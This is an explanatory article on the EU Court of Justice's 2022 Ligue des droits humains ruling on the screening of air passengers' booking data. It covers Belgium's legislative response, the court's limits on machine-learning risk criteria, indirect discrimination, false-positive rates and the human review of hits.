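# Ligue des droits humains v Conseil des ministres: the EU court ruling on algorithmic profiling of air passengers

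## The Belgian case and what the court decided

*Ligue des droits humains v Conseil des ministres* (case C-817/19) is a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on how governments may use booking data to screen air passengers. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged Belgium's passenger data law, which implemented an EU directive. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), issued on 21 June, the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly, and Belgium then had to rewrite parts of its law. The court also barred authorities from screening passengers with self-learning AI systems, which can change the assessment process, its criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

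### From booking to hit

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR) containing the passenger's name and contact details, the itinerary, the means of payment, the travel agency, the seat, the baggage and the names of anyone else on the booking. Airlines collect these data for their own business, but Directive (EU) 2016/681, the PNR Directive, also requires them to send the data, under nineteen headings, to national police units for the fight against terrorism and serious crime. One heading covers advance passenger information (API), which is mostly passport details such as document number, nationality and date of birth. A separate directive from 2004 already required airlines to hand over API data for border control, and this overlap later caused problems in Belgium.

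A passenger information unit (PIU) receives the data. Belgium's, known as BelPIU, opened in January 2018 and has officers seconded from the police, customs, the civil intelligence service and military intelligence. Airlines send it their data 48 hours before the planned departure and again at departure, according to the *Jaarrapport NTTC 2024*, the annual report of the Nationaal Crisiscentrum, the Belgian crisis centre that houses the unit.

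Every passenger then undergoes an advance assessment, which begins with an automated step. The system compares the data with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for, and processes them against pre-determined criteria, which are risk factors set in advance by the PIU, such as a pattern of travel typical of drug couriers. The database comparison can find only people and objects already on a list, whereas the criteria are meant to find people the police do not yet know, which requires checking everyone on board against a risk profile. A positive match of either sort is called a hit. A member of the PIU reviews each hit individually by non-automated means before the unit passes anything on.

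BelPIU's operational staff can see only the hits and the results of targeted searches in stored data. The police or another service can request these searches months or years after the flight. Much of the litigation was about these later searches and how long the data should stay available for them.

BelPIU registered 36,283,054 journeys on 251,052 flights in 2024. A return trip counts as two journeys. For 2025, The Brussels Times' *Belgium made 80 arrests last year by analysing passenger data* (2026) gives 39.62 million journeys, including international bus journeys from the middle of the year. These led to 4,087 alerts to the authorities and 80 arrests by the police, of which 42 were for drug offences and two for terrorism.

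### A lawsuit without a victim

Belgium passed its law on 25 December 2016, nine months after the bombings at Zaventem airport and the Maelbeek metro station. The law went well beyond what the directive required. It covered trains and buses as well as aircraft, and journeys within the EU as well as across its outer border. It let the intelligence services use the data to monitor activities of interest to them, and it allowed processing for border control and to combat illegal immigration. Like the directive, it allowed BelPIU to keep everyone's data for five years.

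The Ligue, then still called the Ligue des Droits de l'Homme, had no client whom the screening had harmed, and did not need one. Under the special law of 6 January 1989, Belgium's Constitutional Court can annul a statute in the abstract, and anyone with an interest may ask it to do so within six months of the statute's publication. An association has such an interest if the statute affects the collective cause that its articles commit it to defend. Without this rule, a lawsuit against covert screening would be nearly impossible, because travellers may never learn that the system picked them out.

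The Ligue posted its application on 24 July 2017, when the six months were almost over. The Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt n° 131/2023* (2023), the French text of the Constitutional Court's final judgment, gives the procedural history. On 17 October 2019 the court upheld several provisions in an interim judgment and sent ten questions to the CJEU for a preliminary ruling, a procedure in which the CJEU answers questions of EU law and the national court then decides the case. The Belgian judges had little choice but to refer the case, since only the CJEU can declare an EU directive invalid.

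The Constitutional Court asked about basic features of the scheme, including whether the PNR headings were too broad and vague and whether a state could collect and screen the data of people it had no reason to suspect. Other questions concerned Belgium's own additions: the intelligence purpose, the PIU's power to approve later searches itself, and the collection of API data on routes within the EU, which the Ligue saw as indirect border control. The court also asked whether a national law could apply the directive's five-year retention period to all passengers, whether or not the advance assessment had shown them to be a risk. It asked, too, whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied and whether the court could keep the law in force temporarily if it turned out to be unlawful.

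Fifteen governments and five EU institutions and bodies, including the Commission and the European Data Protection Supervisor, submitted observations. The CJEU held its hearing on 13 July 2021. Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, the court's independent adviser in the case, gave his opinion in January 2022, and the Grand Chamber ruled that June.

### A serious interference and a surviving directive

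The outcome depends on a rule in paragraph 86 of the judgment. If the wording of an EU act allows more than one reading, judges must prefer a reading compatible with the Charter of Fundamental Rights to one that would make the act invalid.

The CJEU then considered how seriously the directive interfered with the rights to private life and data protection under Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter. A seat number alone reveals little, but the judges reasoned in paragraph 100 that the headings taken together may show a person's full itinerary, travel habits, relationships with other passengers and finances, and perhaps their diet or state of health. The PIU also runs an automated assessment of every passenger, whether or not they are under suspicion. In paragraph 111 the court called the interferences "undeniably serious" and described the scheme as a surveillance regime that is "continuous, untargeted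 and systematic".

The interference did not by itself make the directive invalid. Article 52(1) of the Charter permits even a serious interference if the law provides for it, it leaves the essence of the right intact, and it serves a genuine public aim and goes no further than strictly necessary. Strict necessity was the hardest condition, and most of the judgment deals with it. The judges applied the rule in paragraph 86 to each feature of the directive, identified the reading that would limit it to what was strictly necessary, and made that reading binding on every member state.

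The heading "general remarks" is a free-text field in which an airline could write anything. The CJEU limited it to the details on unaccompanied minors that the directive expressly lists, and narrowed the headings on contact details and payment in the same way (paragraphs 131 to 136). An offence counts as serious crime if it falls into one of the listed categories and carries a maximum sentence of at least three years, which in some countries includes fairly ordinary crime. The court left the list of categories unchanged but told member states to exclude ordinary crime.

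The court's narrow reading of the directive let every passenger information unit (PIU) keep operating, provided each state brought its own practice into line. A finding of invalidity would have removed the EU legal basis for all of them at once. But the directive's text did not change. Its article on retention still provides for five years, so anyone who checks a screening system against the text alone will get the law wrong.

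Leaving aside the conditions on the screening itself, the limits are these:

- Authorities may use PNR data only against terrorism and serious crime, and only where the offence has an objective link, at least an indirect one, with the carriage of passengers by air (paragraphs 153 to 157). Trafficking in people, weapons or drugs has that link by nature. With other offences it depends on the facts.
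- A state may cover all flights within the EU only while it faces a terrorist threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable, for a limited time, and subject to review by a court or an independent body (paragraphs 171 and 172). Without such a threat it has to select particular routes, travel patterns or airports.
- A PIU may hold everyone's data for six months. Beyond that, and up to five years, it may keep only the data of passengers about whom there is objective evidence of a risk (paragraphs 249 to 262).
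- A later search needs new circumstances and objective grounds. A court or an independent authority has to approve it beforehand, and the PIU cannot be that authority.
- No other use is lawful. That excludes border control, action against illegal immigration and the general work of the intelligence services, and it excludes a single database that serves those ends alongside the permitted ones.

Campaigners called the ruling a partial win. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, Access Now, an international one, and the Ligue itself could point to real restrictions, but mass screening on flights to and from the EU had survived. Forget (2025), in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*, emphasizes the gains and describes the CJEU as a bulwark that imposes strict conditions on security measures. Catherine Forget was the Ligue's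 lawyer in the case and would be expected to value the result, but her description fits flights inside the EU fairly well, at least on paper, because untargeted screening became the exception there. The practical value of that change depends on how easily a state can invoke the exception, which Belgium soon showed.

### What Belgium did with the ruling

In July 2022 the Constitutional Court reopened the case and asked both sides what the ruling meant for the Belgian law. The Ligue argued that the law was too vague to meet the new conditions, particularly on the criteria used as "threat indicators". The Council of Ministers, the federal government, replied that parliament had copied the directive faithfully, so the law was valid for the same reasons as the directive. It also argued that intelligence work fell within the permitted purposes, because espionage, extremism and organised crime overlap.

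The Constitutional Court ruled on 12 October 2023 and annulled several parts of the law, according to its own summary, *Judgment 131/2023* (2023). It struck down monitoring by the intelligence services because their tasks extend beyond terrorism and serious crime and have no objective link with passenger transport. It also annulled the rules on later searches, because the law had named no independent body to approve them and neither a public prosecutor nor a customs officer counts as one. The Data Protection Authority was to approve searches until parliament chose a body. The court also struck down the processing of API data on flights within the EU, together with the related border control purpose, because Belgium kept API and PNR data in one database.

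The decision took effect without a grace period because the CJEU had ruled one out. Processing on the annulled grounds was therefore illegal, and the criminal courts would have to decide what to do with evidence the police had obtained that way.

The Constitutional Court upheld the rest of the law on conditions. BelPIU may keep collecting and screening everyone's data, but it may set criteria only for terrorism and serious crime related to the carriage of passengers, and it may not use self-learning systems (machine learning). The court required an individual review of hits within 24 hours, under clear and precise rules that ensure a uniform practice. It interpreted the five-year retention period as the CJEU had, so after six months BelPIU must delete the data of everyone who presents no risk.

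Belgium kept collecting passenger data on all flights within the EU. The Constitutional Court found that the terrorist threat was genuine and present, both in 2016 and at the time of its judgment. *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 25 décembre 2016* (Verherstraeten, Rigot and colleagues, 2024), the explanatory text to the bill that followed, lists the court's evidence: a general threat level of 2 on a scale of 4, the number of reports of terrorism and extremism in 2022, the country's central location, and the many international institutions it hosts. The last two will not change, and level 2 is hardly an emergency. If that is enough, a state like Belgium can use the exception for a very long time. Periodic review is the check on this, and the court gave parliament at most three years to complete the first one.

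Parliament acted quickly on the annulled articles and left the rest. Servais Verherstraeten, the bill's lead sponsor, told the committee that it made only urgent repairs, according to the report of the Chambre des représentants de Belgique (2024), the lower house. The law dates from 16 May 2024 and took effect on 15 July. The adopted text, *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 25 décembre 2016* (Chambre des représentants de Belgique, 2024), limits processing to terrorism and listed serious crimes with an objective link to international transport, and requires an evaluation every three years. Each request for a later search must now set out the offence, its link with transport and the grounds for suspicion. An independent authority must approve the request first, or within 48 hours in urgent cases. That authority is an investigating judge for prosecutors, the police data watchdog for customs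 and, for the intelligence services, the chair of the commission that supervises their methods.

The investigating judge's role may not meet the CJEU's requirement that whoever approves access take no part in the criminal investigation, because in Belgium the investigating judge leads it. In *Avis n° 107/2025* (2025), the Belgian Data Protection Authority (Autorité de protection des données) raises the concern that the same judge could authorise a search and then take over the case. The ministers responsible answered by citing a passage in which the Constitutional Court called investigating judges independent and impartial, but the authority noted that this did not answer its question. It also complained that parliament had cited urgency as grounds for not consulting it on the 2024 bill, although it can deliver an urgent opinion in five working days.

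Its opinion concerned a draft decree listing the qualifying offences, which the government was still preparing in October 2025. On 18 July 2026 the cabinet approved a separate draft bill on the use of API data for border control and sent it out for advice, according to the Conseil des ministres' *Traitement des informations préalables sur les passagers (API)* (2026).

Belgium departs furthest from the ruling on retention. The 2024 law left the five-year article unchanged, and Verherstraeten and colleagues defended keeping all the data. They argued that if the terrorist threat justifies screening all flights within the EU, it also establishes a risk for all passengers, and so justifies holding all their data for five years while the threat lasts. They cite Pitruzzella's opinion and an earlier CJEU judgment on telephone and internet data. The argument is hard to accept. In paragraph 257, the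 CJEU considered passengers about whom neither the advance assessment nor any later check had revealed anything, and found no connection between their data and the aim of the directive. If a general threat makes every one of them a risk, the six-month limit protects nobody. The Nationaal Crisiscentrum's report on 2024 lists retention and flights within the EU as the two points on which Belgium still needed new rules. The Constitutional Court's deadline for the first review fell in October 2026.

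## Setting the risk criteria: what the court allows and what it rules out

Under the PNR Directive, the automated step can check bookings against databases or pre-determined criteria. In paragraph 180 of the judgment, the CJEU told member states not to rely on any method that the directive does not expressly mention. A program that only scores passengers on how unusual they seem, without using a database or pre-determined criteria, therefore has no legal basis.

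### Databases

The directive lets a PIU compare PNR data with "relevant databases", including those on people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have placed under alert. The word "including" left the list open, and the text did not specify which other databases might count, what they could contain or whether a private company could run them. In paragraph 184, the judges considered the possibility that a PIU might check each booking against one database after another, including those that intelligence agencies keep for other purposes. They called this data mining and objected that it would produce a detailed profile of people solely because they intended to fly.

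The court therefore allowed PIUs to compare PNR data only with databases on persons or objects sought or under alert, the one kind that the directive names (paragraph 188). This covers lists of wanted suspects and stolen passports but excludes credit files, tax records, phone records and social media, even if the police would find them useful.

The PIU may use a wanted list only if the police or another competent authority manages it or, in the case of an EU or international database, uses it in its work against terrorism and serious crime. The PIU may use the list only for offences with a link to air travel, and the grounds for putting someone on it must be objective and non-discriminatory (paragraphs 190 to 192). Advocate General Pitruzzella had proposed that the authorities must have developed the database for fighting terrorism and serious crime, according to the CJEU's press release,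 *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-817/19 Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The court instead considers the kind of list and its use. That makes it easier to use the Schengen Information System (SIS), an EU alert system that also serves border control, although a PIU would still have to leave out alerts unrelated to serious crime.

PIUs will find it hard to verify that other bodies listed people fairly. Haitsma (2023), in *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication*, objects that the court made PIUs responsible for this without telling them how to check, although past ethnic profiling may have shaped the lists. An alert may also contain very little to check. Biltgen (2024), in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions*, a speech by one of the judges in the case, describes how Spain turned away two Algerians married to Spanish citizens because of German alerts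 in SIS that gave no reason. In 2006 the court held that Spain should first have verified whether the two posed a genuine threat.

### The two grounds for banning self-learning systems

The directive calls the risk criteria "pre-determined", and in paragraph 194 the court concluded that this excludes "artificial intelligence technology in self-learning systems ('machine learning')". The ban covers unreviewed changes to the criteria or their weights. Even if analysts write every rule by hand, the system is banned if a program adjusts the weights each night and nobody checks the result.

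In paragraph 195 the court added a second ground, opacity. If nobody can find out why a program produced a hit, the officer reviewing the hit has nothing to check it against, and supervisors cannot tell whether the processing was lawful. The passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, because it is hard to challenge a result as discriminatory without knowing what produced it.

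The CJEU cited point 228 of Pitruzzella's Opinion for both grounds. According to the press release, he objected to opacity and concluded that a PIU may not use machine-learning systems that make it impossible to find out why a match occurred. EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights* gives the reasoning, which is that human review is effective only if the reviewer can understand why the algorithm produced the match, and self-learning systems cannot guarantee that. Thönnes (2022), in *A cautious green light for technology-driven mass surveillance*, found the argument implausible. Pitruzzella had derived the ban from the directive's "system of safeguards", and Thönnes, who had worked on a similar case against the directive, saw no support for it in the text. Five months later the judges relied first on the word "pre-determined", which gives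 the ban at least some basis in the text.

The two grounds apply to different systems. A points table that adjusts itself overnight is not pre-determined, even if anyone can read it. A neural network that never changes after training may count as pre-determined and still be too opaque. The EU legislature could remove one ground by deleting "pre-determined" from the directive, but it cannot override Article 47 of the Charter, the basis for the other. Daniel Mügge, in Verfassungsblog's *Squaring the triangle of fundamental rights concerns* (2023), draws a similar distinction and reads the ban as applying for as long as people cannot understand the output.

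### How much machine learning survives

Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls the ruling a de facto ban on machine learning. She limits this to systems that fail to guarantee an effective remedy, but doubts that many will guarantee one. She argues that choosing a model's input features in advance does not make the model pre-determined, because training still produces the decision rules. She also doubts that technical explanations will satisfy the court. Interpretability researchers try to represent the mathematics of a model, whereas the judges were concerned with the duty of public bodies to account for their decisions. The precedents the judges cited on remedies dealt with a visa refusal and an EU citizen refused entry to a member state, where people need the reasons for the decision about them.

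Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, written two days after the ruling, denies that the court prohibited self-learning algorithms as such. He thinks it barred systems that change their criteria without any human involvement, systems too opaque to allow a remedy, or both. He concedes that this may cover most of the AI software available in 2022. But future software might provide satisfactory reasons, and some training methods already combine automatic learning with human intervention. He warns that security agencies could therefore get round the ban "if they just use the right AI systems".

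Janneke Gerards takes a third position in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), that machine learning is allowed under very strict conditions. She finds paragraph 194 ambiguous. She distinguishes training, which ends when someone validates the model, from learning that continues while the model is in use, when people easily stop understanding how it works. She would have liked the court to require safeguards against discrimination within the training process itself, which presupposes that some training is lawful.

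Part of the dispute is over a comma in the English text, which separates "machine learning" from the words "capable of modifying without human intervention or review". The comma makes those words seem to describe machine learning in general, which favours Kuşkonmaz's reading. But that description would be wrong, because a trained model normally stays the same until someone retrains it, so the phrase makes better sense as a condition. The court was also tentative about opacity, writing that it "might be impossible" to understand a match and that the technology "may deprive" people of a remedy. This wording is more consistent with a test of whether people can explain a system than with a ban on a technique. Biltgen restated both paragraphs almost word for word in 2024 without settling the matter.

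Thönnes's reading fits the text best, but it differs less from Kuşkonmaz's in practice than it seems to. Both treat explanation as a test that learned models must pass, and they disagree mainly about how many could.

### Four designs

Suppose a PIU wants to find drug couriers. An analyst writes a rule that flags anyone travelling on a known trafficking route with a ticket bought in cash at the last moment. Gerards quotes an almost identical example of a pre-determined criterion from the European Commission. This method is clearly lawful because a person sets the criterion, only a person can change it, and the reviewing officer can see why a passenger matched. The rule may still be unlawful because of its content.

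Suppose the PIU trains a model on old bookings and finds a pattern: two-night return trips, booked through a certain type of agency, with a large suitcase. An analyst examines the pattern, decides that it makes sense for couriers and writes it out as a rule. The PIU then applies only the rule, not the model, to live passengers. This is probably lawful, and it is the safest way to use machine learning here. The directive lets PIUs process PNR data to update their criteria, as Kuşkonmaz notes, and the finished rule is fixed and readable.

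However, the analyst has to make a real decision. In paragraph 199, the court referred to behaviour that suggests crime in light of the authorities' findings and experience. A correlation alone does not meet that standard. Gerards imagines an algorithm that links terrorism with late booking, frequent visits to the airport toilet and messages in a certain language. An analyst who copied this pattern into a rule could not explain why it was suspicious. Someone challenging the rule could also cite Thönnes, who describes the ruling as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms both to develop criteria and to apply them.

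PNR data are another problem for any trained model. Airlines collect them to move passengers efficiently, and Haitsma reports that they contain errors, missing fields, and fictitious names and passport numbers that people enter when a flight changes at the last minute. He adds that the PNR system has produced few results from which to derive reliable criteria. Belgium's unit, with two terrorism arrests in 2025, has almost nothing on which to train a terrorism model.

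Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the ruling allows a trained model that scores passengers directly, if the PIU freezes, tests and approves it before use. The model's weights stay fixed, so the way it scores passengers doesn't change without review. The court also refers to "pre-determined models or criteria", which seems to leave room for a trained model. However, similar wording appears in its earlier case on telephone and internet data, and "models" may mean only traveller profiles. The directive also requires PIUs to set the criteria in cooperation with the police and other authorities (paragraph 189), and approving weights produced by a training run is arguably not the same as setting criteria.

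Whether a frozen model is too opaque depends on its type. If training produces a table of eight features worth a few points each, an officer can add up the points and tell a judge which features counted. An officer cannot do this with a deep neural network. Software can generate a fluent justification for a score afterwards, but it may not give the actual reason for the match, which is what the court wanted to know. A PIU that insists on a frozen model should choose one simple enough to read. Even a simple model carries a legal risk that the PIU could avoid by having an analyst write the rule.

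A model that retrains itself and puts the new version into service is clearly unlawful. All three readings rule it out, even if every version is easy to understand. Having an officer approve each day's changes would not make it lawful if he cannot follow them, because a review means little unless the reviewer is able to refuse. If someone does examine and test every version before it goes live, the PIU is in effect running a series of frozen models, which raise the same legal doubts as any other frozen model.

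### The content of the criteria

Even when the method is lawful, paragraph 198 requires each criterion to target people whom the authorities might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime. The judges relied on the directive's wording, which refers to involvement in "a" terrorist offence or serious crime, and on its preamble, which confines criteria to offences for which they are relevant. A PIU should therefore be able to name the offence to which each criterion relates.

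The court also steered PIUs towards conduct by allowing them to consider how people prepare for and make a journey, a point the German government had made at the hearing (paragraph 199). Haitsma lists examples from the Commission: travel agencies or credit cards that traffickers use, inconvenient routes, odd prices, and baggage that does not match the itinerary.

Criteria may "in no circumstances" be based on a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on this list, but using them is still risky. The directive's preamble also rules out decisions that discriminate by sex or age, as Haitsma notes, and nationality can easily act as a proxy for ethnic origin. In paragraph 197 the CJEU held that the prohibition also covers indirect discrimination, so a neutrally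 worded criterion is unlawful if applying it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage.

In an invented example, a rule flags passengers who bought last-minute tickets in cash from a travel agency. Of a million passengers, 50,000 belong to one ethnic group, many of whose members buy from neighbourhood agencies that take cash. The rule flags 1,000 people in this group (2%) and 1,900 of the other 950,000 passengers (0.2%). The group makes up 5% of all passengers but 34% of those flagged.

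The rule concerns only conduct and does not mention ethnic origin, so it is not direct discrimination, but it still looks like indirect discrimination. It flags 990 innocent people in the smaller group and 1,881 among the rest, so an innocent member of the smaller group is ten times as likely to come under suspicion. The PIU might reply that the rule is equally accurate for both groups, with one hit in a hundred leading to a real courier in each, but that would not remove the disparity. Discrimination law often allows an authority to justify a neutral rule that has unequal effects. The court mentioned no such defence in paragraph 197, and it gave no figure at which a disparity becomes unlawful.

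The court also requires criteria to take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances (paragraph 200), which can reduce the disparity. The idea came from the Commission's answer to a question from the judges. Suppose most of the group's hits are families visiting relatives, and the PIU exempts passengers who travel with children and stay for more than two weeks. If this removes 900 of the group's hits and 950 of the others, the rates fall to 0.2% for the group and 0.1% for other passengers. The disparity is then two to one instead of ten to one, and the officers have 1,050 hits to review instead of 2,900.

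In practice, the PIU would not know any of these rates. PNR data have no field for ethnic origin, and the directive forbids PIUs to process the data in a way that reveals it. This is the basis of the main scholarly criticism. Haitsma argues that the court banned indirect discrimination without giving any guidance on preventing it. Without statistical analysis, a PIU may not recognise which details act as proxies, or stand-ins, for a protected characteristic. It also cannot delete every possible proxy, because names, addresses and travel dates can all be proxies and the data would be useless without them. Thönnes and Vavoula also point out, in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), that an address can stand in for religion, race or ethnic origin.

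Gerards is also sceptical of relying on human experience, because officers are prone to stereotypes too. The court may therefore have replaced one risk of discrimination with another. She sees no reason to assume that profiles written by people would produce fewer errors or be more transparent.

The critics are right that the court left the hard part to the PIUs. But it made the effect of a rule decisive, so a PIU cannot defend itself by pointing to neutral wording. That effect can be measured without recording passengers' ethnic origin in the PNR system. An independent statistician could survey volunteers on a route about their background and how they booked, then apply the rule to their answers. The PIU could also run pairs of invented bookings that differ only in the name or address, to see whether the result changes. The court required neither test, but both would help a PIU show that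 it had met paragraph 197.

Rules that people can read help here too. An analyst may be as biased as a model, but a supervisor who sees "cash" and "travel agency" in the analyst's rule can ask which passengers pay that way. If the model is opaque, the supervisor can't see which criteria it uses and so wouldn't know what to ask about.

Finally, the PIU has to review its criteria regularly, update them as circumstances change and use its experience to reduce false positives (paragraph 201). A self-learning system would do some of this automatically, but the court wants people to be responsible for it. This is difficult for a PIU with a frozen model. Gerards warns that a model that cannot adapt to new data soon loses its relevance. Each retraining, however, requires a new approval. The court did not say how often the PIU must review its criteria. At Belgium's current volume, a PIU that did so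 once a year could apply a discriminatory rule to nearly 40 million journeys between reviews.

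## Checking the hits: false positives, human review and the right to challenge

In paragraph 106, the CJEU noted that at least five of every six people identified automatically in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on individual review, to be false positives. The judges expected some error because PIUs screen unverified booking data. But they called this number "fairly substantial", and it explains much of what they went on to require of PIUs.

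### Where the five in six comes from

The court took the figure from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which accompanied a review of the PNR Directive. The Commission had collected statistics from national authorities, commissioned a legal study of 23 member states, held workshops and visited six countries. According to the document, the automated step picked out 0.25% of all passengers in 2018 and 0.59% in 2019. After review, PIUs passed on 0.04% of all passengers in 2018 and 0.11% in 2019. Reviewers therefore dropped about 84% of the people identified in 2018 and 81% in 2019, so the court's "at least" five in six (83%) is correct for 2018 but slightly too high for 2019.

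The Commission used the same numbers to defend the scheme. In 2019, PIUs passed on only about one passenger in 900, which the Commission took as proof that the screening was well targeted and left nearly all honest travellers alone. Both readings are arithmetically sound. They differ because the Commission counted all passengers, while the court counted only those the system had picked out.

Member states did not compile these statistics in a uniform way, however, and the Commission itself thought them unfit for hard quantitative analysis. Some PIUs discard even correct hits on wanted people if the alert concerns an offence outside the directive, so a dropped hit is not always a false positive. Hits that are passed on can also be wrong, and the police often did not tell PIUs what had come of them, citing confidentiality, data protection or unfinished investigations. In one country the police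 thought they had no legal basis for sharing this information.

The percentages also combine database hits with criteria hits, and some states had barely begun to use criteria, so nobody can tell from these figures how well the profiling performed.

### Why the court still found the system suitable

A measure that restricts fundamental rights must be capable of achieving its aim. In paragraph 123, the court accepted that false positives and false negatives (offenders the system misses) limit the system's suitability. The court still found the system suitable because it had already identified some passengers who presented a risk. This is a low threshold, since a system meets it by contributing something to its aim. In one of the Commission's examples, a passenger previously unknown to the police arrived with four kilograms of heroin and matched criteria written after the arrest of other smugglers.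 National authorities supplied such examples themselves, without saying how many innocent people the same criteria had picked out.

Given the error rate, the court held in paragraph 124 that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly. If officers approve hits without really examining them, the court's reason for accepting the system no longer applies.

### Why false positives dominate

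When the Advocate General gave his opinion, EDRi attributed the high error rate to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000,000 passengers are involved in serious crime. The criteria correctly flag 9 of them and wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 999,990 passengers, or about 1,000 people. The PIU therefore receives roughly 1,009 hits, of which fewer than 1% are correct.

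In this example, the officers then review the hits, clearing 95% of the innocent passengers and keeping all 9 offenders. About 59 people remain, of whom about 50 are innocent, so even after a very good review the police receive more than five wrong names for every right one. This ratio resembles the court's figure only by coincidence, because the court's figure describes hits before review. If the officers defer to the system more often and clear only half of the innocent passengers, 509 people remain.

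Better detection would hardly help, because catching the tenth offender would add only one correct hit to a thousand wrong ones. The officers would have to clear more than 99% of the innocent people flagged before half of the names they passed on were right. Their review cannot find the tenth offender, because he never produces a hit.

### The German figures

Germany publishes more figures than the Commission did because the Left Party keeps asking about passenger data in parliament. The federal government (Bundesregierung) answered one set of questions in *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025), which covers 2024. Its *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) gives the figures for 2025.

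| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PNR records | 548.0 million | 627.9 million |
| Passengers (may count frequent flyers repeatedly) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database hits | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from criteria hits | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Arrests | 1,525 | 1,556 |

Statewatch's *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel* divides the number of arrests in 2024 by the number of records, which gives a rate below 0.0003%. Airlines may send several records for the same passenger on the same flight, so the rate per passenger is higher, at about one arrest per 100,000. Neither rate measures how often hits are wrong. A closer measure is the share of cases that reviewers dropped, which was 58% in 2024 and 59% in 2025.

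In its answer, the German government gave 67,059 as the number of transfers based on alerts for objects, not people, and added that nobody had evaluated what the authorities did with them. The answer therefore does not support Statewatch's claim that Germany also flagged and searched more than 67,000 people without taking further action. heise online's *BKA*, a news report on the same answer, describes the figure correctly. It is unknown how many of these passengers the authorities searched or what they found. In 2025 there were 76,204 such transfers, and nobody had evaluated those either.

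The arrests come from alerts on wanted people, and police confirmed each passenger's identity at the airport. They show that database matching can find wanted people, but not that the system can spot an unknown offender. An arrest is also not a conviction, and the government does not break the arrests down by offence, so outsiders cannot check that they all concerned terrorism or serious crime.

The government reports no outcomes for criteria hits, the part of the system closest to algorithmic profiling. These hits made up 3% of cases in 2024 and 2% in 2025. The German criteria are much narrower than those in the invented example, producing about 44 cases per million passengers in 2024 instead of 1,009 hits. But if only 10 passengers in a million were offenders, about three-quarters of those 44 cases would be false positives, even with criteria that caught all 10.

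Haitsma cites far worse early results. Germany's false positive rate was reported in 2019 as 99.7%, and in Austria only 0.1% of hits were correct. He concludes that the criteria were ineffective. They may have been, but if databases produced as large a share of hits then as they do in Germany now, most of the errors came from matching passengers to lists rather than from the criteria.

### What the reviewer must do

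The court requires member states to adopt clear and precise rules for the human review of hits, and each PIU to set objective review criteria, so that officers treat similar hits alike (paragraphs 205 and 206). The review criteria must help the officer decide whether the passenger may really be involved in an offence that the directive covers. They must also help the officer verify that the automated processing, including the criteria and databases it uses, does not discriminate.

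Under paragraph 204, the PIU may not pass on a result if the review finds nothing that could give rise to a reasonable suspicion. In the invented example, a hit has less than a 1% chance of being right, so a match alone can hardly be enough. In one of the Commission's cases, the criteria flagged a passenger as possibly travelling to a terrorist training camp. The passenger's travel history then showed many earlier trips to the same place and attempts to conceal the destination. The court put no number on reasonable suspicion, so it is unclear whether a group in which 9 of 59 are offenders would meet the standard.

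Database hits are easier to verify. The officer can compare dates of birth and document numbers to see whether the passenger is the person on the list, then check that the alert concerns a relevant offence.

The PIU must also hold a result back if it has reason to believe that the processing is discriminatory. An officer looking at one booking will rarely have such a reason, because indirect discrimination shows only across many hits. Someone therefore has to examine the results in bulk, which requires good records. Paragraph 207 obliges PIUs to document all processing in the advance assessment, including the human review. For an auditor to verify that a review was lawful, the record of each hit would need to state which rule or list produced it, what the officer checked and why the officer passed it on or dropped it.

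The police may not take a decision that seriously affects someone based only on the automated result. If the PIU officer's review and the automated result differ, the review prevails (paragraph 208). The police must also make sure that both the automated processing and the review were lawful.

The PIU's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national supervisory authority may inspect them (paragraph 212). The court added in paragraph 180 that both need enough staff and money to do this. The Commission reported in 2020 that in many PIUs the data protection officer helps to develop the criteria. This can catch a bad rule early, but it means that officers have to monitor rules they helped to write. The Commission expected more independence from officers who are neither on the PIU's staff nor subordinate to its head. It also found that one member state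 had not transposed the duty to give the supervisory authority access to the logs, and that two others had done so incorrectly.

### Whether officers can correct the system

Haitsma argues that the court overlooked automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's result too much. Citing research on algorithmic systems in general, he attributes it to mental laziness, a lack of the skills needed to challenge a result, and a belief that algorithms are superior. Some officials instead follow the computer selectively, accepting results that fit their own prejudices. He expects heavy workloads and vague procedures to make errors more likely.

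The published figures show that officers did not simply approve every hit. They dropped four-fifths of the people identified across the EU and well over half of the cases in Germany. But nearly all the German cases came from databases, where a mistake can be easy to see, for example when the wanted man was born in 1961 and the passenger in 1994.

A criteria hit gives the officer no such fact to check. The booking fits the profile by definition, so the officer has to judge whether there is an innocent explanation. Officers are most likely to defer to the system on these hits, and the German figures don't give a separate rejection rate for them.

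Workload alone does not settle the matter. The German PIU handled about 247,000 cases in 2025 and had 100 posts in June 2026. If everyone in the unit reviewed hits, each person would have roughly eleven cases per working day. But some staff do other work, including handling the 7,120 requests for later searches that the unit received in 2025, and the volume of records has grown by 38% since 2023.

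Officers may also clear real offenders by mistake. Someone who sees a hundred false hits for every real one gets used to clearing people, so the assumption that the review keeps all 9 offenders is optimistic. A PIU could measure both kinds of error by mixing old cases with known outcomes into the officers' queue, or by having a second officer review a sample without seeing the first decision.

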